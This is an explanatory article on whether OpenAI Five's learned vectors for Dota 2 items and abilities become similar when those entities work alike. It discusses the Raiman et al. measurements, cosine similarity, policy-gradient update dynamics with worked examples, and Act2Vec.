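# Do game-playing reinforcement learning agents learn similar vectors for game entities that work alike?

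## What is an entity embedding, and when are two game entities functionally similar?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network uses to represent one discrete thing, such as a word, a product in a shop or a spell in a video game. The numbers usually start out random, and training adjusts them. Programs that learn games by trial and error often keep one vector for each entity the game names, such as an item, spell, unit, card or action. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reported that in OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, some entities that do the same job ended up with similar vectors, though nobody had told the agent which ones were alike. How much that finding proves depends on what "similar" means, both for the vectors and for the entities.

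### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own spells, called abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a large building in the enemy base. Heroes collect gold, mostly by killing enemy heroes and the small computer-controlled soldiers that march across the map, and spend it on items. An item may make a hero stronger or let it do something new.

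Players build many of the better items out of lesser ones. The gaming site Hotspawn gives the example of the Crystalys, which requires a Broadsword, some Blades of Attack and a recipe that costs 500 gold. Once a hero has all the parts, the game merges them. The Magic Stick gains a charge when a nearby enemy uses a spell, and a player can use the charges to restore the hero's health and mana, the resource used to cast spells. A Magic Stick, two Iron Branches and a recipe make a Magic Wand. The Force Staff, according to DotaCoach's *Force Staff*, suddenly pushes its owner or an ally across the ground. A Force Staff, a Dragon Lance and a recipe make a Hurricane Pike.

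### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what happens, but nobody shows it the right move. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into probabilities of actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards for OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, including 5 points for a win, minus 1 for the death of a hero, and 0.006 for each unit of gold.

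A game involves about 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to work out which ones contributed to the result. The training method relies on the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than the policy's average in that situation. If the agent can expect 10 points on average from some position, and casting a certain spell there leads to 12, the advantage is +2, and training makes the spell a little more probable in similar positions. A negative advantage makes it less probable. The agent trained against copies of itself, which is called self-play. It played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. According to OpenAI, it played 180 years' worth of games every day.

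### From an identity number to a vector

A neural network computes with numbers, and much of Dota 2 comes in numbers already. A hero has so much health; a spell will be ready in so many seconds. The identity of an item is different. Suppose the game lists the Magic Stick as item 7 and the Force Staff as item 8. Those numbers are only labels, and a network that received them as quantities would start from the false hint that a Force Staff is slightly more of whatever a Magic Stick is. (Engineers do sometimes take this shortcut. Berner and colleagues admit to feeding in one such label as a plain number to save work, and adding a proper embedding for it later.)

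The usual remedy is a table with one row for each entity. If there are 200 items and the designers allot four numbers to each, the table has 200 rows and four columns. When a hero carries a Magic Stick, which is item 7, the network looks up row 7 and passes its four numbers to the later layers. Multiplying a row of 200 numbers, all zeros except for a 1 in seventh place, by the table gives the same four numbers.

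The entries in the table are parameters, like the network's other adjustable numbers. After a batch of games, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probabilities of the actions that led to reward, and it adjusts row 7 along with the other parameters. The row of an item that appeared in none of those games gets no such adjustment. The label 7 only selects the row, so two items with the same function begin with unrelated rows. If those rows become similar, something in the training or the network's design must have caused it.

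OpenAI Five used embeddings widely. At each step, a hero's network received about 1,200 categorical values, including the names of items, abilities and temporary effects, along with 14,534 ordinary numbers. Berner and colleagues report that each action's embedding has length 128.

An entity's embedding differs from the network's representation of a whole situation, though the two are easy to confuse. The Magic Wand's row in the embedding table stays the same throughout a game, whoever carries the wand and however many charges it holds. The network receives the number of charges separately. OpenAI Five condensed all its observations into a single vector and passed that to an LSTM, a type of layer that carries a memory from one step to the next. This layer's internal vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the final agent, is called the hidden state. It changes at every step, 7.5 times a second,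 while the table's rows change only in training. Raiman and colleagues studied both embeddings and hidden states, by different methods, and a result about one does not carry over to the other. Berner and colleagues also use the term "unit embeddings" for vectors that are not rows in a table, which the network computes afresh for each unit on the map from its current health, position and so on.

### Why similar vectors matter

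Interest in similar vectors long predates game-playing agents of this kind. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local representations, in which a network gives each thing its own computing element, from distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many elements. Each element in a distributed representation takes part in the patterns of many things.

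In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Under the local scheme, the network stores this by changing the connections of the chimpanzee element and leaves the gorilla element unchanged. Under the distributed scheme, it changes the connections from all the elements active in the chimpanzee pattern, so its response to gorillas also shifts if the gorilla pattern overlaps with that one. This generalisation is automatic, but it can also do harm. Hinton and colleagues call it interference when the two things are unrelated.

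They extend the example by supposing that part of the pattern is identical for all apes and the rest distinguishes one ape from another. If gibbons and orangutans also like onions, learning this reinforces the onion fact in the shared part. If they don't, corrections confine the fact to the part specific to chimpanzees. The same reasoning applies to a game-playing agent, which is why one would look for overlap between its entity vectors. If Magic Stick and Magic Wand have similar vectors, practice with the stick could improve play with the wand.

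Word vectors are the immediate precedent for entity embeddings. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, noted that many language systems treated words as indices in a vocabulary, with no notion of similarity between them. They proposed the skip-gram, a simple model that gives each word a vector and adjusts it until it is good at predicting the words that appear nearby in text. Because similar vectors yield similar predictions, words that appear in similar contexts, such as "France" and "Italy", end up with similar vectors. In a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) plotted countries with their capitals and found the pairs arranged in a regular way, although they had not given the model any information about what a capital city is.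 They note that a word's vector can be seen as representing the distribution of contexts in which the word appears.

Raiman and colleagues cite both papers as the motivation for their own measurement. But the parallel is loose, because a skip-gram model is trained to predict context, whereas a game-playing agent is trained to maximize reward. Even words that appear in similar sentences can differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do.

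### Cosine similarity

To say that two vectors are similar one needs a measure, and the customary one is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v it is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, and each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine similarity is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, so the two point in nearly the same direction. With w = (2, −2, 1) in place of v, the dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so u and w are perpendicular and their similarity is 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. The vectors'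 lengths don't affect the similarity, so multiplying every entry of u by ten would leave its similarity to v at 8/9.

### Three senses of functional similarity

Two game entities are functionally similar if they do similar things or are best used in similar ways, regardless of their names or appearance. This definition covers at least three different relations, which are easiest to state for actions.

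One is sameness of effects. Actions a and b have the same effects if, in every state s of the game, they bring the same reward and make each next state s′ equally probable:

r(s, a) = r(s, b) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, b), for all s and s′

Under a strict standard, two entities are functionally similar if an agent could always swap one for the other and lose nothing. Almost no two entities in Dota 2 meet this standard, but some come close. According to DotaCoach's *Magic Wand*, the wand restores 15 health and 15 mana per charge, holds up to 20 charges and has a 15-second cooldown. The guide site DOTAFire says the Magic Stick restores the same amount per charge, but holds only 10 charges and has a 17-second cooldown. (Valve, the game's publisher, revises such figures from time to time.) Either item restores 90 health with six charges, but when fully charged the stick restores 150 and the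 wand 300.

The Hurricane Pike and the Force Staff are harder to classify because whether their effects are similar depends on the target. According to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Hurricane Pike*, the pike works like a Force Staff when a hero uses it on itself or an ally. When used on an enemy, it pushes the hero and the enemy apart, then allows the hero five attacks on that enemy from any distance.

In *The Natural Language of Actions*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) proved a bound on how much a policy's value can change when it ignores a small difference between two actions' effects, in a setting where reward depends only on the state. Suppose that, for every next state, the logarithms of its probability under the two actions differ by less than ε. Evening out the policy's probabilities between the two actions then changes its value by at most 6γε/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is a number below 1 that sets how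 heavily later rewards count. The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, it is informative only when ε is below about 0.0000002, because values in that setting cannot exceed 100 anyway. But the bound shrinks to zero as ε does, so actions with close enough effects are interchangeable for practical purposes.

Actions can also be similar because they are useful in the same situations. A hero who is nearly dead and being chased by an enemy could use a Magic Wand to heal or a Force Staff to push themselves out of reach. The two items' effects have almost nothing in common, but good players would often use them in the same situations. Word vectors capture this kind of similarity, and Tennenholtz and Mannor applied the method to actions by treating a sequence of actions as a sentence. When they trained a skip-gram on 70,000 human drawings of squares, the vectors for the pen strokes fell into four regions,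 one for each main direction.

Conversely, entities with similar effects can be used on different occasions. Magic Stick and Magic Wand do nearly the same thing, but a player has the stick early in the game and later turns it into the wand, so they are typically used at different times. An agent with two identical items might even learn to always use the left-hand one, in which case their uses wouldn't overlap at all.

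The remaining relation is equal worth. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. OpenAI Five's reward scheme gave 2.25 points for destroying a first-tier tower, a defensive building, and 2.25 for destroying a shrine, a different kind of building. If a hero could finish off either, and the game would go equally well afterwards, the two attacks would be worth the same, although they leave different buildings standing. Actions with identical effects always have equal worth, but actions with equal worth in a single state can be very different. For a hero at full health and mana in a quiet corner of its own base, spending one charge of the wand may be worth almost the same as taking one step to the left. Equal worth in every state is a much stricter condition. The wand and the staff don't meet it even in the pursuit where both are useful, since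 a single charge of the wand restores 15 health and a good shove from the staff may save the hero's life.

Raiman and colleagues write of "functional similarities" in one place and "situational similarity" in another, and define neither.

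## What did the OpenAI Five study measure and find?

Raiman and colleagues observed that OpenAI Five kept its skill when the game changed during training, and that it coped with human opponents despite having trained only against copies of itself. They suspected that it had acquired "some learned abstraction of fundamental game mechanics" and that this helped it in situations it had never seen. Because the network received most of the game's attributes as embeddings, they thought it plausible that the embeddings encoded functional similarities.

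Comparing the vectors is sensible, but finding no similarity would have been weak evidence that the agent treats the items differently. An agent can treat two items alike even if their vectors are very different, as long as its later layers respond to both in the same way.

### The agent

OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in the LSTM. Five copies of the network play together, one for each hero on the team, with the same parameters but separate hidden states. Berner and colleagues trained it from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, but only 180 of those days counted because of restarts and reversals. During that time, Valve repeatedly revised the game and the engineers altered the network. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the team carried the learned parameters through more than twenty changes, using a procedure they called surgery.

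The agent learned to play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. On April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Later that month OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. (The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.)

Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the practice games, while up to 1,536 GPUs calculated the changes to the parameters. At full size, each update used almost 3 million time steps of play. With batches that large, even an item that few heroes carry probably appeared in most updates, so its embedding could be adjusted often. The system saved the parameters as a new version after every 32 updates.

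### Where the embeddings enter

An item can have more than one embedding in this network. A network diagram that OpenAI (2018) published during training shows separate embeddings for types of unit, item, ability, modifier (a temporary effect on a unit) and pickup (an object lying on the ground). All of these embeddings are on the input side, where they represent what is in the game.

After looking up a Magic Stick's row, the network attaches the item's other numbers, such as its charges, and passes the result through two ordinary layers. It does the same for the hero's other items, then combines the outputs by max-pooling, which keeps the largest number at each position and so gives the same result whatever order the items come in. The result joins the rest of the hero's data before reaching the LSTM. The final agent observed up to 16 items and 6 abilities for each of ten heroes, or up to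 160 item names and 60 ability names at every step.

Using the Magic Stick is also an action, and each action has an embedding on the output side. To choose an action, the network converts the LSTM's output into a vector and takes its dot product with the embedding of each available action. The higher the dot product, the more likely the network is to choose that action. In the games against OG, the agent had an average of 8.1 available actions at a time. This counts "use the Force Staff" as one action, because the network picks the target separately.

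In the diagram, the model also uses an embedding of the chosen action to help select the target. Berner and colleagues list a 128-number embedding of the previous action among the inputs for the next step. Neither description makes clear whether all these uses share the same embedding table.

Raiman and colleagues say their plot compares "pairs of actions" and that the prefix "item_" in a label stands for using the item. The plotted vectors are therefore most likely action embeddings, not the vectors that represent what a hero is carrying. This matters because a network could have similar vectors for *using* two items but quite different ones for *seeing* an enemy carry them.

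Berner and colleagues also report a case that gives reason not to read too much into every learned vector. They had once used a table with four rows of learned numbers to show the agent how much its heroes were sharing their rewards. They soon dropped the experiment but left one row in place as a constant input of 128 numbers. A team member later discovered that replacing those numbers with zeros improved the agent, which then won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Changing the numbers in random directions always made it worse. Training had evidently missed an easy improvement, and the team could not explain why zeros helped.

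### The chosen pairs

Raiman and colleagues started with "a predetermined list of attributes known to be similar", though they don't explain how they compiled it. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair in the final agent and in earlier saved versions, which gave them a curve for each pair. For comparison, they also plotted the average pairwise similarity.

They show eleven of the pairs, labelled with the game's internal names. (For example, "invis_sword" is the item players know as the Shadow Blade.) They don't say what each pair has in common, but a Dota 2 player could easily guess in most cases.

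| Pair | Likeness |
|---|---|
| Force Staff and Hurricane Pike | Both push a hero across the ground |
| Medallion of Courage and Solar Crest | Both can weaken an enemy's armor or strengthen an ally's |
| Shadow Blade and Silver Edge | Both make the user invisible for a short time |
| Magic Stick and Magic Wand | Both turn stored charges into health and mana |
| Orchid Malevolence and Bloodthorn | Both stop an enemy from casting spells for a few seconds |
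| Radiance and Ring of Basilius | Both affect nearby units, and both have a switch |
| Boots of Travel and Town Portal Scroll | Both teleport the user across the map |
| Gyrocopter's Call Down and Sniper's Shrapnel | Both bombard an area from a distance |
| Death Prophet's Carrion Swarm and Lion's Impale | Both damage enemies in a path in front of the hero |
| Necrophos's Death Pulse and Queen of Pain's Scream of Pain | Both damage the enemies around the hero |
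| Death Prophet's Exorcism and Sven's God's Strength | Both greatly raise the damage a hero deals for a while |

Five of these pairs are an item and a better item that players build from it: the staff and the pike, the medallion and the crest, the two blades, the stick and the wand, and the Orchid and the Bloodthorn. Building the better item uses up the lesser one, so a hero rarely has both. The last four pairs in the table are abilities of different heroes, so no hero ever chooses between them. In nearly all the pairs, then, the agent rarely or never had to choose between the two. If training made their vectors similar, it did so mostly on separate occasions when the agent used one or the other.

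"Use the Hurricane Pike" is one action, whether a hero is pushing an ally, as with a Force Staff, or getting away from an enemy. A single vector has to represent both uses, so one wouldn't expect it to have a cosine similarity of 1 with the Force Staff's vector, even if the agent played perfectly.

Radiance and Ring of Basilius are the odd pair. According to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Radiance*, that item burns enemies within 700 units for 60 damage a second, and its owner can turn the burn on and off. The ring, as a fan's guide called *Ring of Basilius* (2015) describes it, gives mana regeneration and armor to allies, and using it toggles whether units other than heroes benefit. One item hurts enemies and the other helps friends. What they have in common as actions is that using either one flips a switch. (Valve may have changed the ring between 2015 and the study.)

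### How the similarities changed

At version 0, before any training, all the pairs were about equally dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.03, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Random starting numbers would produce something like this, because the cosine between two random directions in 128 dimensions is rarely more than 0.2 from zero.

By about 5,000 steps, the chosen pairs' similarities were clearly above the average, and they kept rising until they levelled off at around 30,000 steps. The average stayed near 0.03 throughout, so training did not simply turn all the vectors in a common direction, which would have raised every pair's similarity. A "step" here seems to mean a version, since the plot's horizontal axis counts versions. If so, 5,000 steps represent 160,000 parameter updates, and 30,000 represent 960,000.

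Raiman and colleagues call the final similarities high, but they don't give a value for any individual pair in the text. The labels on the plot's vertical axis stop at 0.8, so no pair can have risen far above that. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so two vectors with that similarity are much alike but not interchangeable.

### Similarity and skill

We can't tell how well the agent played at each point on these curves without knowing which training run they come from. OpenAI Five's original run had passed version 220,000 by April 2019. After the match with OG, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, to measure how much time their surgery had saved. Rerun's training began on May 18, 2019 and lasted about two months. It used the final network and the final version of the game from the start, and needed about a fifth of the original's computing.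 Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the original.

Elsewhere in their paper, Raiman and colleagues follow the agent's training up to version 56,000, a range that fits Rerun much better than the original run. One of their graphs provides more direct evidence. It shows how successive versions rated their chances of winning while replaying the first game against OG. Berner and colleagues publish the same comparison and identify versions 0 to 56,000 as Rerun's. The similarity curves therefore probably come from Rerun too, although Raiman and colleagues refer only to "the final trained OpenAI Five agent". If so, the curves describe an agent that never went through the game changes that had prompted the hypothesis.

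Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a system that rates players by their results against one another. An agent that acts at random is rated 0, a program they wrote by hand about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of the time. They give Rerun's rating at the start of training and at four later points, when they began to change a training setting. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the similarity curves also come from Rerun.

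| Iteration | Day | TrueSkill | Similarity of the chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No higher than average |
| 15,000 | 13 | 210 | Above average and rising |
| 23,000 | 20 | 232 | Still rising |
| 43,000 | 33 | 245 | Level |
| 54,000 | 42 | 258 | Level |

Most of the gain in rating came early, as did the separation of the pairs. But the agent kept improving after the similarities levelled off. Between iterations 43,000 and 54,000, its rating rose by 13 points, enough for the later agent to win roughly 90% of its games against the earlier one. This later improvement did not require the pairs to become more similar.

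If the run is Rerun, as assumed above, a cut in the learning rate does not explain why the curves levelled off. The team reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its former value, but only at iteration 54,000, long after the curves had flattened. The comparison with skill still proves little. Many things about a network change quickly at the start of training and slowly later on, so two curves can share that shape without being connected.

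### What the authors concluded

The same paper also examines planning. OpenAI Five chose one small action at a time, without the ready-made longer routines that some researchers give their agents, and Raiman and colleagues wanted to know how it pursued goals over minutes. They trained small networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict later events from the LSTM's hidden state, such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy. The decoders detected signs of such plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. A decoder can find an upcoming attack in the hidden state whether or not the vectors for Magic Stick and Magic Wand are similar, so this result doesn't show whether entities that work alike have similar vectors.

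Raiman and colleagues claim "empirical evidence" of planning. They are less consistent about the embeddings. When presenting the curves, they say the curves indicate "a growing understanding of how these components relate to one another", but in their conclusion they claim only "preliminary evidence of a semantic understanding of game attributes".

The more cautious wording is better, but even its use of "understanding" goes beyond what the study measured. Raiman and colleagues showed that the agent's vectors for some actions that people who know the game consider alike became more similar than average. They did not test whether altering the vectors changed the agent's play, or whether practice with one action in a similar pair improved its use of the other.

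## Why might training for reward alone give similar entities similar vectors?

The chosen pairs in OpenAI Five grew more similar during training, although the agent was not rewarded for similarity. In a very simple network, training pushes an action's embedding toward the hidden states in which the action does better than the alternatives and away from those in which it does worse. Two actions that do well in the same situations get similar pushes, which can make their embeddings more similar even if they started far apart.

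### How training changes an action's embedding

Suppose that a network scores each action a by taking the dot product of its embedding e_a with the hidden state h. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(e_a · h) / Σ_b exp(e_b · h)

Taking exponentials makes every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose the agent takes action c, and c has advantage A. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) works out how training then changes the scores. The score of c changes in proportion to (1 − π(c))A, and the score of every other action a in proportion to −π(a)A. Because a score is a dot product with h, the embeddings themselves move along h:

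- for the action taken: Δe_c = η (1 − π(c)) A h
- for every other action: Δe_a = −η π(a) A h

Here η is the learning rate.

These are the changes after a single choice. To find the average change in e_a, weight each choice the agent might have made by its probability. The agent takes a itself with probability π(a), which contributes π(a)(1 − π(a))A(a). Its other choices contribute −π(a) times the sum of π(c)A(c) over all c other than a. Together these come to π(a) times the difference between A(a) and the policy's average advantage. That average is zero, because an advantage is measured from the policy's own average, so only π(a)A(a) remains. Averaging over the situations s that the agent meets gives

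average Δe_a = η × average over s of [ π(a|s) × A(s, a) × h(s) ]

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a version without h, for a policy that stores a separate score for every action in every situation. In such a policy, what the agent learns in one situation has no effect on any other. The factor h connects situations and also gives each push a direction.

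Zabounidis and colleagues also show that the changes to all the embeddings add up to zero, because when one action gains probability, others lose it. If n vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine similarity is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.01 for a hundred actions. This training can therefore make particular pairs much more similar, but it can hardly raise the average. The flat average of about 0.03 that Raiman and colleagues observed is roughly what the softmax would produce.

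### A worked example

In a simple example, a hero carries both a Magic Stick and a Magic Wand and has only three actions: use the stick, use the wand, or attack. The hero is in danger half the time and safe the other half. In danger, the hidden state is (1, 0), healing with either item earns 1 point, and attacking earns nothing. In safety, the hidden state is (0, 1), attacking earns 1 point, and healing earns nothing. The learning rate is 2, which cancels the factor of one half from averaging over the two situations.

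The starting embeddings are (0.1, 0.2) for the stick, (0.2, −0.1) for the wand and (0.2, 0.2) for the attack. The stick's embedding is perpendicular to the wand's and points in nearly the same direction as the attack's.

In danger, the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34. The agent heals 66% of the time and earns 0.66 points on average, which gives healing an advantage of 0.34. The stick's first number rises by 0.31 × 0.34, or about 0.11. In safety, the agent uses the stick with probability 0.36 and also earns 0.36 on average. The stick's advantage is −0.36, and its second number falls by 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. The same calculation for the other actions, repeated three times, gives this:

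| Updates | Stick | Wand | Attack | Cosine, stick and wand | Cosine, stick and attack | Cosine, wand and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, 0.20) | (0.20, −0.10) | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1 | (0.21, 0.07) | (0.32, −0.20) | (−0.03, 0.43) | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | (0.30, −0.07) | (0.42, −0.31) | (−0.22, 0.68) | 0.93 | −0.53 | −0.81 |
| 3 | (0.38, −0.21) | (0.51, −0.42) | (−0.39, 0.93) | 0.99 | −0.79 | −0.88 |

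After three updates, the angle between the stick's and the wand's vectors has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 10. Training has mostly made the original difference between them small relative to their lengths, rather than removing it. The distance between the two vectors falls only from 0.32 to 0.24, while the stick's vector doubles in length and the wand's triples. The updates also get smaller as the agent improves, because an action that the agent almost always takes has an advantage close to zero. Even two identical actions can therefore end up with a cosine similarity below 1.

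The calculation used nothing about the items except the reward they earned. If the second item had been a Force Staff, and shoving the hero out of danger had also earned 1 point, every number in the table would be the same. This mechanism therefore produces similar vectors for actions that are useful in the same situations, whether or not their effects are similar.

### Does OpenAI Five fit the simple case?

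The formula applies to the way OpenAI's final network scores actions, provided that h is the output of a layer after the LSTM rather than the LSTM's hidden state. OpenAI's diagram of the network shows that a softmax follows the dot products.

The example kept h fixed for each situation, but in a real network the earlier layers also learn, so h changes from one update to the next. Zabounidis and colleagues assume fixed hidden states in their proofs and name this as a limitation. The formula still gives the direction in which each update pushes an embedding at that moment, but we can't use it to predict where the embedding will be after a million updates.

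Berner and colleagues also used Proximal Policy Optimization, which discourages large changes to an action's probability in one round of training, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Both can change the size of the updates to the vectors, and Adam can also change their direction somewhat.

During training, the agent also received a small bonus for spreading its probability over several actions (an entropy bonus), which should help the embeddings of similar actions converge. Suppose the stick and the wand are exactly interchangeable. Using the stick nine times out of ten earns the same reward as using each half the time, so reward alone doesn't determine the split. The entropy bonus is highest when the split is even, and an even split requires the two embeddings to have the same dot product with h. If the dot products match in enough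 different situations, the embeddings must be identical.

Learning to choose targets may also have shaped the action embeddings. OpenAI's diagram from June 2018 uses them only to score actions, but by August OpenAI was also using them to choose targets. If both uses share one embedding table, targeting mistakes also change the embeddings, and actions that need the same kind of target get similar updates. That might bring the vectors for the Force Staff and the Hurricane Pike closer together, for example.

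### Embeddings used as inputs

An embedding that describes what is in the game, such as an item an enemy is carrying, learns by a different route. It has no score of its own. The network multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and passes the result through many more layers before it affects any action. Training works backward from the end of the network and calculates a correction g for the output of that first multiplication, meaning the direction in which a change would have improved the result. The item's embedding x then moves by

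Δx = η × average of Wᵀg over the occasions when the item was present

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Two items get similar pushes when their presence calls for similar corrections. Suppose the agent keeps chasing enemies who own a Shadow Blade, and they turn invisible and escape. The corrections make the network less inclined to chase when that item is present. An enemy with a Silver Edge escapes in the same way and calls for much the same corrections.

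Some of these corrections come from predicting reward rather than choosing actions. OpenAI Five also estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, and Berner and colleagues report that this estimate shares a network with the policy. Correcting errors in the estimate also changes the input embeddings. Two items that raise the expected reward equally could therefore get more similar vectors, even if a player would use them quite differently.

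The max-pooling that combines a hero's items adds a complication. At each position, a correction goes back only to the item that supplied the largest number, so an item that never supplies the largest number at any position gets no correction.

Input and output embeddings can end up very different within a single network. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, compared the two in networks that predict the next word of a text. They argue that input vectors should be similar for synonyms, and output vectors for words that could replace one another. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of words in each table, then correlated the distances from the two tables. The correlation was 0.13 in their small LSTM network and 0.16 in the large one, compared with 0.77 in a skip-gram model. In the small network, the output vectors also matched human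 judgments of similarity better than the input vectors did on all five tests. These networks learned from text instead of reward, but corrections reach their tables by the same two routes, so OpenAI Five's curves for actions are a poor guide to its input embeddings.

### When the mechanism fails

Two excellent spells may keep their random starting vectors for a long time if the agent rarely uses them, because the push on an action is proportional to its probability. An action with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.5 gets a push of 0.25 along h. One with probability 0.001 and advantage 1 gets a push of only 0.001, though it is the better action. Berner and colleagues found that an agent given a new action sometimes quickly learned never to take it, and so never found the few situations where it helps. Adam's rescaling partly offsets small pushes, but it can't make up for missing experience.

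Input embeddings have a version of this problem, since an item's row changes only when the item is present. *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings* (2017) tested how well a language model could learn a new word from very few sentences. With one sentence, adjusting only the word's input embedding barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from adjusting its output embedding. With ten sentences, adjusting the input embedding helped somewhat, but still much less than adjusting the output embedding.

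Actions that do different things can also get similar vectors because they are rarely possible. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and let them choose actions that were impossible at the time. One action, descending, works only on a staircase. Every failed attempt elsewhere pushed its vector away from the current hidden state. Because hidden states on staircases were much like the others, the probability of descending on a staircase also fell, from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. Any two actions that are nearly always impossible would have their vectors pushed in the same way, whatever the actions do. OpenAI Five largely avoided this because hand-written filters removed many unusable actions, such as spells that were still recharging.

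*Entities the agent must tell apart.* Suppose a hero has a weak healing item and a strong one that takes longer to recharge. The weak one is better for a scratch and the strong one for a serious wound. The two do the same job, but in either situation one has a positive advantage and the other may have a negative one, so training pushes them in opposite directions. The softmax fixes how far apart their scores must be:

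ln( π(a) / π(b) ) = (e_a − e_b) · h

To choose the strong item 99 times as often as the weak one, the agent needs a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6, between their logits. The two items therefore can't have identical embeddings if the agent is to play well. This constraint doesn't apply to two items that a hero never holds together, which may have made it easier for pairs like the stick and the wand to become similar.

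*Different situations.* Entities that work alike can also get less similar vectors if the agent uses them in different situations. Death Prophet's Carrion Swarm and Lion's Impale have similar effects but belong to different heroes, and the network adds information about the hero it controls before the LSTM. Suppose that h is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for the position of the enemies and one for the hero. The pushes on the two spells then share only the first part, and the cosine between them is 0.5. If h consisted mostly of information about the hero, the cosine would be close to 0. The stick and the wand have a milder version of the problem, because players use them at different stages of the game and the time since the start is one of the agent's inputs.

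Later layers can remove the difference between two embeddings, so training may not make the embeddings themselves similar. Suppose two items have the input embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer adds the two numbers in each. The layer outputs 1 for both, so the network treats the items identically, though their cosine similarity is 0. Any further correction would move both embeddings along (1, 1). Adding 1 to each number, for example, would give (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. But if the agent already handles both items well, training makes no further correction and the similarity stays at 0.

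Action embeddings used only to score actions have no later layers, but they too can differ in ways that don't affect play. Every push on an action embedding is along some h. If h only varied within 100 of the 128 dimensions, the part of each embedding in the other 28 would keep its random starting value and have no effect on play. Two actions could then have the same probability in every situation but noticeably different vectors.

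### Learning from records of play instead

The skip-gram method of Tennenholtz and Mannor, which they call Act2Vec, gets vectors for actions without using reward to train them. It needs records of play by people or agents who already know what they are doing. The method rests on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

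PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Skip-gram training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of an action's vector and a context's vector approximates their PMI minus a constant. Actions with the same PMI for every context therefore tend to get the same vector.

Tennenholtz and Mannor prove a lemma about the case where the context is the next state of the game. Let K be a group of actions such that, for any two of them and for all states s and next states s′,

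| PMI(a₁, s′ | s) − PMI(a₂, s′ | s) | < ε

Giving every action in the group the group's average probability turns a policy π into a new policy π_K. The values of the two policies differ by at most 6γε/(1 − γ)⁴, the loose bound mentioned earlier.

The proof compares where the two policies lead. The PMI condition means that the actions in K make nearly the same next states likely, so after one step the policies' probabilities over states differ by at most ε in total, and after t steps by at most tε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward at step t also differs by at most tε. What remains is to add up tγᵗε over all steps. Here Tennenholtz and Mannor make a slip and use the formula for the sum of t³γᵗ. The correct sum gives a much tighter bound:

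change in value ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value changes by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100, compared with 594,000 under the original bound.

The lemma makes strong assumptions. Reward must depend only on the state, the records must come from policies that are optimal for some task, and the contexts must be next states. A complex game has too many states to estimate these PMIs well, so Tennenholtz and Mannor used neighboring actions as context in their experiments, including one on the video game StarCraft II. The lemma therefore does not cover the vectors they trained.

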